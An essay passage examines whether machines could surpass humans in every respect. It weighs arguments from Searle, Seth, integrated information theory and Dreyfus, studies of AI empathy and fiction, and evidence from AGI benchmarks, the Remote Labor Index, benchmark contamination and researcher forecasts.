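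Intuition is also unreliable about a system this large. Computing one token of an LLM's answer by hand could take thousands of years, so it is hard to imagine what someone who had memorised such a program would be like.

The fifth step is the important one for the class claim, because Searle grants there that the room performs as well as a native speaker. His argument is also about programs rather than machines in general. In a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, he accepts that a manufactured molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would presumably think. He concludes only that running a program is never enough by itself to produce thought, because a program manipulates symbols by their form, while thoughts have meanings.

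### If experience counts as a respect

Chalmers set such objections aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. This makes it possible to test whether a machine has surpassed people, but it leaves out enjoyment. A machine could be better than people at everything they do and never enjoy any of it. Someone who counts enjoyment could reasonably say that such a machine had not surpassed people in every respect.

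Surpassing people at enjoyment could mean enjoying strawberries more than anyone ever has, or taking a milder pleasure in many more things, but nobody knows how to measure either in a machine. It also seems odd to call enjoyment an ability, since people don't usually exercise it as they do arithmetic or tact.

Consciousness would matter to a comparison of performance alone if people needed it to do certain things well. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. They do better than chance but worse than people with normal sight, so in humans conscious vision goes with better performance. If a task required experience, unconscious machines would do it badly, and ordinary tests would show this. Chess programs play well, so chess evidently does not require experience, unless those programs are conscious.

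### Whether computation could be enough for consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism, after Searle. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. In his account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's state to keep it alive, and feelings such as hunger and anxiety grow out of this regulation. The same program can run on many different chips, but what brain cells compute is hard to separate from what they do to stay alive. Seth therefore thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, though he does not rule it out.

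Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that computers could be conscious. It identifies consciousness with how much a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately, a quantity Tononi calls Φ (phi).

A simplified version of the measure can be shown with two switches. Each starts on or off at random, and at every tick each copies the other's last position. Someone who knows both positions can predict both of the next ones, which is 2 bits of information. Someone who looks at only one switch can predict its next position no better than chance, so the whole has 2 bits that the parts lack. If each switch instead copied its own last position, an observer could predict each one separately, and the whole would add no information.

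On this theory, whether a system has experiences depends on its physical wiring, not its software. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a small network and a simple computer that simulated it exactly. The two were very different by the theory's measure, even though they did the same thing. A computer that perfectly emulated a person's brain could therefore act just like that person without having the same experiences, though hardware wired more like a brain might have them.

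Integrated information theory has had a mixed reception. In 2014 Aaronson pointed out that it implies that some simple grids of logic gates are more conscious than people, and Tononi accepted the result. An experiment with 256 people, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both the theory and a leading rival.

Functionalists think that anything with the right organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. In a radio interview in January 2025, Hinton asked listeners to imagine replacing one of their neurons with a tiny device that responded to signals in exactly the same way. They would presumably still be conscious, and the same would seem to be true after each further replacement. Hinton said he thought AI was already conscious.

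Chalmers has long used a more careful version of this argument. Since the devices pass on the same signals, the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, the person would still sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever, and would be wrong. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that a system duplicating a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would duplicate the mind too. This would apply to an emulation, but not necessarily to a program that gave the same answers by other means.

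Seth replies that such devices may be impossible, because neurons do much more than pass signals. Some may fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. A device that matched only the signals would preserve the person's behaviour, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether it also preserved their feelings.

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted functionalism as a working hypothesis, listed features that scientific theories link with consciousness, and looked for them in AI systems. They found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. This conclusion depends on functionalism, and no experiment has yet shown whether functionalism is true.

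### Bodies and practical knowledge

Another objection is that some abilities need a body. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people. Much of this knowledge is know-how they can't put into words. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left briefly steers to the left, but few could say that they do this.

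Turing had already discussed a related argument. Some people inferred that humans aren't machines because nobody can write down rules for what to do in every situation, not even for every fault in a traffic light. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, with the laws of nature that govern their bodies. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey the laws of nature. Neural networks learn from examples, so they don't need a written rule for every situation.

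Landgrebe and Smith write that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and governs most human behaviour, and that machines will never acquire it because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". They are right that text contains little of it. For example, a recipe might call for kneading dough until it is smooth without specifying how hard to press.

But cameras, motion trackers and force sensors can record what a cook's hands do, and a robot can collect its own data by practising. Figure's experiment with household chores showed that recordings of human activity can greatly improve a robot's performance. A skilled body does everything through movements and forces that instruments can in principle measure. To rule out practical intelligence in machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rely on their general argument that such behaviour is too irregular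 to learn.

Machine senses already beat human ones in some ways. An artificial fingertip that Meta presented in 2024 can resolve details about 7 micrometres across, whereas people usually cannot distinguish two points on a fingertip that are less than a millimetre apart. Robots are still clumsy, so the main difficulty now is using such signals.

Smell is harder to compare. In 2023 Brian Lee, Alexander Wiltschko and colleagues trained a neural network on descriptions of how about 5,000 molecules smell, then tested it on new molecules against a panel of 15 trained people. For 53 per cent of the molecules, its description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. The network predicted these descriptions from chemical structure, without smelling anything. It was also scored against the human average, so the best possible result was perfect agreement with people.

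A robot with good senses would largely meet Dreyfus's objection, at least for skills, but not Searle's or Seth's. In *Can Computers Think?* Searle imagines sitting inside the robot's skull, where the signals from its cameras reach him as more symbols that he doesn't understand. Seth's objection would remain because the robot would still not be alive.

### Kind words from a machine

In 2019 a review for the British government called empathy and compassion essential human skills that "AI cannot replicate". Within a few years, studies found that people rated chatbots' replies as more empathic than those of health professionals.

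*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots did significantly better in 13 of them, and human dermatologists did better in the other two. In the studies whose data could be combined, chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

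The studies have serious limits. They compared only written text, which left out a doctor's voice and face, and the raters were never the patients who had asked the questions. All but one study used an unvalidated measure of empathy. Some of the human replies came from unpaid doctors answering strangers on Reddit, who may not have been trying to be warm. In one of these comparisons, raters judged 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers empathic and only 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

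LLMs' replies are rated as more empathic partly because they follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how three LLMs and people with a background in psychology replied to the same 101 Reddit posts. Raters scored the LLMs' replies about 0.4 standard deviations higher on empathy. About nine in ten of the LLMs' replies first restated the writer's situation and reassured them that their feelings were valid, then gave advice or information, compared with 61 per cent of the human replies.

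Most of these experiments tested single replies, and a formula that works very well once can irritate by the tenth time. Supporting a friend through a long illness also involves remembering last week's bad news and noticing when the friend has gone quiet. A machine might come to surpass people at that too, but ratings of one message are little evidence that it has.

The LLMs in this comparison never told the writer about a similar experience of their own. The people with a psychology background did so in 17.2 per cent of their replies, and in a second study 68.2 per cent of the popular Reddit comments did so. As with the former drinker's speech, a machine could claim such an experience, but the claim would be false.

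People also care who is replying. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave 6,282 people replies written by AI and told some of them a human had written theirs. Those told this found the replies more empathic and supportive, though less so if they suspected the supposed human had used AI. The effect does not always appear. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that readers preferred AI's relationship advice whichever label it carried.

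In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in the night. Each time, participants picked a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "human" or "AI". In the first experiment they chose the human deck 57.1 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

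The human replies in that experiment came from undergraduate research assistants. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality or obtained from trained crisis responders. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and people chose the human deck 62.1 per cent of the time. The AI's large lead over ordinary helpers was therefore only a slight one over good helpers, even in writing, where it has the greatest advantage.

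None of these ratings measures whether the machine cares. Wenger and colleagues describe a dispute between critics who call AI empathy fake, because they say a machine feels nothing and has no real wish to help, and others who think it matters more whether the recipient feels comforted. Both can be right, because a person can comfort someone without caring about them, as a nurse might with a patient she dislikes, or care about someone and still fail to comfort them.

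A machine could care about someone if caring means reliably acting for their good, even when it is inconvenient, and people could test whether it did. If caring also means being sad when that person suffers, whether a machine could do it depends on whether machines can be conscious, which is unsettled. Many people seem to want the sadness as well. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that they still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it.

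### Stories and their authors

Blind comparisons of fiction are a modern equivalent of Jefferson's sonnet. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked three LLMs and 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing to imitate the style of 50 acclaimed authors. When the LLMs were given only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases. After the LLMs were trained further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing in 62 per cent of cases. Lay judges preferred the AI's writing both before and after this training.

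*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which the results depended a lot on who was reading. Agreement among judges was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On writing quality, trained readers scored 0.41 and general readers only 0.08. The general readers' overall preference for AI was therefore slight, and they mostly disagreed with one another.

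These results are strong evidence that a machine can beat trained writers at imitation. They are weaker evidence about original fiction, and the AI needed the authors' books for the experts to prefer its writing. To surpass the best humans at this task, it would have to write a better passage in an author's style than the author could.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a smaller study of original fiction, in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with authorship labels that were sometimes false. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories more highly but placed more value on human authorship. Six stories are too few to show much about human and machine writers in general. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that about 900 other people tried to tell human texts from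 AI ones and were right 39 per cent of the time in one test and 52 per cent in another. People who said they had a literary background did worse than the others.

Jefferson could accept all this and still say that the machine had felt nothing. Few readers would mind that in a thriller, but in a memoir or a love letter it matters a great deal whether the writer lived through the events or meant the words, and better prose would not make up for a lack of experience or sincerity.

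### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), objects to the whole comparison between machine and human intelligence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work". Vallor thinks such definitions reduce human intelligence to completing tasks. She calls present AI tools "dark inside" and writes that nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman for being fast. Superman is superhuman, in her view, because he also loves, grieves and doubts more deeply than other people.

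When Vallor put this to Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked what would prevent a silicon machine from performing the same computations as a brain. That is a good answer to someone who thinks machines will always fail at certain tasks, but Vallor was asking whether there is more to being human than performing tasks. She allows that the brain might be a kind of biological computer.

Her objection counts heavily against OpenAI's definition, which leaves out everything people do without pay. It counts less against the class claim, which covers unpaid abilities such as consoling a friend and doesn't say that a machine with all of them would be more than human. Whether machines could ever have the feelings she describes is a separate question, which would remain open even if present systems have no inner experience.

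Vallor also says that anyone who treats playing with their child as a search for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong". A machine might surpass a parent at keeping a child amused, teaching her and staying patient. But a child who wants to play with her father wants him in particular, and a more entertaining stranger would not replace him.

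## What the abilities of current systems show

No existing machine surpasses people in every respect. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are far ahead of people at some kinds of thinking and behind at others, and both sides of the argument cite these systems as evidence about what machines could ever do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic description of such a profile in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, adapted psychologists' tests of each, and made each ability worth up to 10 points. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

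| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, clear prose, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
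| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experiences and keeping what was learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with a total score of 90 points but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. The total hardly matters for the single-machine claim, because one machine would have to surpass humans in every domain.

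The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, and a model that proved theorems no person has proved would get the same score. A system could therefore get full marks in every row and still be far from surpassing the best humans.

### What has changed since GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, so evidence of newer systems' strengths and weaknesses has to come from other tests.

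GPT-5 lost its reasoning points on visual puzzles and on working out an unstated rule from feedback. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests much the same abilities. The player enters an abstract game without instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, and the score partly depends on how efficiently the player acts. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tried the games on 458 people and that humans could solve every game.

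In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September, and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November.

These figures depend heavily on how testers run the model. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, and that its 99.9 per cent came from a second setup with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the best score from May.

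Vision has improved less evenly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on a set of spatial puzzles, on which people averaged 88.9. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. A year later, GPT-5.6 could finish the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4 per cent on a chart-reading test, up from 44.8 for the previous version. Neither result comes with a human score, so it is hard to say how much of the gap with people remains.

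GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. It read, wrote and calculated much faster than people, but was slow at any task that involved images, sound or a mouse. Newer models that the Center for AI Safety tested on freelance work in 2026 still could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game.

Models also make things up. On a test of obscure facts, without internet access, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions. Claude models gave false answers much less often, though still more often than people. Physical skill is missing from the table because Hendrycks and colleagues left it out on purpose. Including it would add another low score, since robots have trouble with laundry.

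### Learning on the job

Memory storage scores zero because a chatbot's weights stay fixed after training. The chatbot can still remember what a user said a minute ago because the whole conversation goes into the network again as input each time it produces more text. But a model with fixed weights starts every new session as it was on the day of its release, so it can't gradually learn on the job the way a new employee learns which clients are touchy and which forms the accounts department rejects.

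Developers get round this by giving models very long inputs, search tools and files for keeping notes. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward and recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had devised (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that access to saved files helped Claude Fable 5 at the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it helped an older model.

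Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive, overload the model's attention, and are inadequate for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. They have a point about practical skill, because reading good notes on negotiating before every meeting doesn't make someone an experienced negotiator. But the class claim is about performance, and a machine that matched an experienced employee by consulting notes would still have the capacity.

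So far machines do not seem to have surpassed humans in every respect over long periods. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary on the models of September 2026, says that these models do not adapt to a user over months.

Nothing suggests that the obstacle is permanent. Training already stores new information in a network's weights, but doing so efficiently, continuously and without damaging what the network knew before is difficult. Khoja and Hiscott expect this to need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, and they expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

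### The Remote Labor Index

Tests of separate abilities don't show whether a system can combine them to finish a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of freelance projects that clients had commissioned. The 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, and together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000 (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety.

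The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges then compare its work with the paid professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3 per cent for the model the company released on 9 November. It also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent.

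Part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026 came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. These changes make the comparison with the first results less exact, but human freelancers also have software and time to revise.

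When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that should have produced the picture was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's engagement ring looked good at first, but close inspection showed a flaw in how the prongs held the stone. An automated judge missed flaws like these and rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the human judges' figure of 6.25 per cent.

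If two equally good professionals did every project, each would score at least 50 per cent on this scale, because a tie counts towards both scores. If the judges called a fifth of the comparisons ties, for example, each professional would win 40 per cent and tie 20, for a score of 60. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent therefore means that, over the whole mix of projects, it was still worse than the people whom clients had hired.

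The index compares one system with a different specialist for each project, so Fable 5.2's score of 41 per cent does not mean that it was worse than a typical person, or even a typical freelancer. A jewellery designer who also had to animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan would probably score much lower. Because the index compares one system with many specialists, it is a fairly good test of the single-machine claim, but it has two limitations. A professional who charges $200 is seldom the best in the world, and a tie counts in the machine's favour even though the machine has not surpassed the professional.

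The average also does not show what the system is good at. A score near 41 per cent could come from doing moderately well in all 23 fields or from doing very well in nine and failing in the rest. The Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested in 2026 did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some jobs that a skilled professional does quickly. In this respect the index's results fit the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted.

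### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that it does. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They think people demand too much of machines. No individual person knows everything or can do every job, so general intelligence can't require either. They argue that it doesn't require a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking lost the use of nearly all of his without becoming less intelligent.

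Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, describes three tiers of evidence:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at international olympiads, solves problems at doctoral level in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
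3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues held that leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They did not require LLMs to reach the third, because very few people do. Some of the mathematics that AI systems produced later in 2026 arguably reaches the third tier, but that is only one field.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues had weakened the definition. They write that the founders of the field meant flexible competence in unfamiliar circumstances, and that a good score on a fixed list of tests is poor evidence of that. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could then do the same with new photographs, but nobody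 concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

The pigeons are a good warning against inferring one ability from another, but they give no reason to doubt an ability that someone has tested directly, since the birds could sort photographs. Marcus and his colleagues also object that similar outputs can come from very different processes. That matters for whether LLMs think as people do, but the class claim is only about how their performance compares.

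Knowing when to withhold judgment is a cognitive capacity, and people were better at it than LLMs in an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

Other parts of the reply are already outdated. It played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, applied to questions that were sometimes merely obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is famous.

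Much of the dispute is over what "general" means. A machine could have human-level general intelligence by Chen and colleagues' definition and still be worse than an ordinary person at remembering what happened last week. Such a machine would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and fall far short of what the single-machine claim requires.

### Leaked questions and gamed scores

Landgrebe and Smith give a more basic reason to distrust such comparisons, arguing that many benchmark scores measure the developers' skill at raising them.

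Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults in open-source software. A model passes if its repair satisfies the project's own tests. Developers came to rely on a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, whose problems people had checked, and by early 2026 the top systems were scoring about 80 per cent on it. In February OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the results. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct repairs. Models from several companies could also reproduce some official solutions from memory, so they had probably seen them in training.

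Remembered solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it. OpenAI looked for flaws only among the problems that its model had failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not cover the problems that the model had passed.

A harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. The best models at first scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this drop occurs because the new test's tasks are longer and more difficult.

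Selective reporting can inflate scores even when no test data has leaked. Landgrebe and Smith cite a finding that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good versions and each rating has a random error of about 10 points. The highest of the 20 ratings will be about 19 points too high on average.

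They connect these cases through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that benchmarks "face growing questions about their reliability", though it adds that progress is outpacing them.

Leaked answers cannot explain success at tasks that had no known answers when the model's training ended. These tasks include proving theorems for the first time and the forecasting contests, where the events had not yet happened. They also include two open problems in the physics of black holes, which the new models solved before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-5.6 also beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended.

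The ARC-AGI-3 results are slightly weaker evidence. ARC Prize runs these tests on unpublished games, which models could not have memorised. Developers could still have trained models on the published games or imitations of them, which would teach the models what such games tend to be like. People have also played other games, but probably not thousands made in the same style.

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on tests that are hidden during training, constantly renewed and hard to optimise for. Forecasting meets all three conditions reasonably well, since new questions arise every day, yet AI systems have not failed at it.

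They also concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis. The audits remove some of the evidence that machines have general abilities, but add no evidence that machines can't have them.

### What researchers and sceptics expect

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when machines will do things rather than whether they can. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks at which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047.

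Other respondents to the same survey forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could do every occupation better, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 69 years later, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The answers also predate the first reasoning models.

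Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated how soon AI would reach particular achievements. In a 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025.

Many specialists doubt present methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in 2025 that 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine and that "we don't even know if they're possible". He thinks that many technical innovations are still missing, and that AI companies avoid the problem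 by saying their models will find the solutions for them.

Newport's complaint is about what Anthropic and OpenAI can do with LLMs. Despite his title, he doesn't argue that superintelligence is impossible, and he points out that some of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that play games or drive cars, have little to do with LLMs. If he is right, people have not yet found the right program and may be working on the wrong kind of system.

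The philosopher Dan Williams defends a milder scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and immediately transform the world, but he says that responsible sceptics should not suppose that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could reproduce. In his view, the best sceptical arguments suggest that progress will be slower than enthusiasts expect and that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful. His position is consistent with the class claim.

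### From what exists to what is possible

One success is enough to show that machines can surpass people in a particular capacity, as chess programs did by beating the best human players. Failures are much weaker evidence that machines cannot surpass people in a capacity, because that claim covers every machine that could exist, and developers have built only a tiny fraction of those.

How much a failure should count depends on how surprising it would be if the capacity were within reach. Let p be the probability someone gives, before looking at the evidence, to the idea that no machine could ever surpass people at some capacity. Let f be the probability that machines would still be behind by now even if they could eventually get ahead. After learning that machines are in fact behind, that person should raise p to

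p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the initial probability that a permanent barrier prevents machines from matching a human capacity is 10 per cent. How much their failure so far should raise that probability depends on how likely they would be to fail without a barrier. If developers have barely begun to work on the capacity, that likelihood might be 80 per cent, and the failure raises the probability of a barrier only to about 12 per cent. If developers had worked hard on it for fifty years while machines overtook people at nearly everything else, the likelihood might be 10 per cent, and the same failure would raise the probability of a barrier to about 53 per cent.

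The ARC-AGI-3 scores show why a recent failure deserves little weight. In May 2026 a sceptic could cite games that ordinary people solved and the best models could not, but by September that example no longer held.

Past successes can also lead people to overestimate future progress, because machines tend to overtake people at the easier things first. The remaining capacities may be harder, so a long run of successes does not guarantee another, let alone a single machine with every capacity.

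Among the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, long-term memory storage looks most like a barrier, because its score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the total more than doubled. But that period was only two years, and developers can already work around the problem by retraining the model, though this is slow and expensive.
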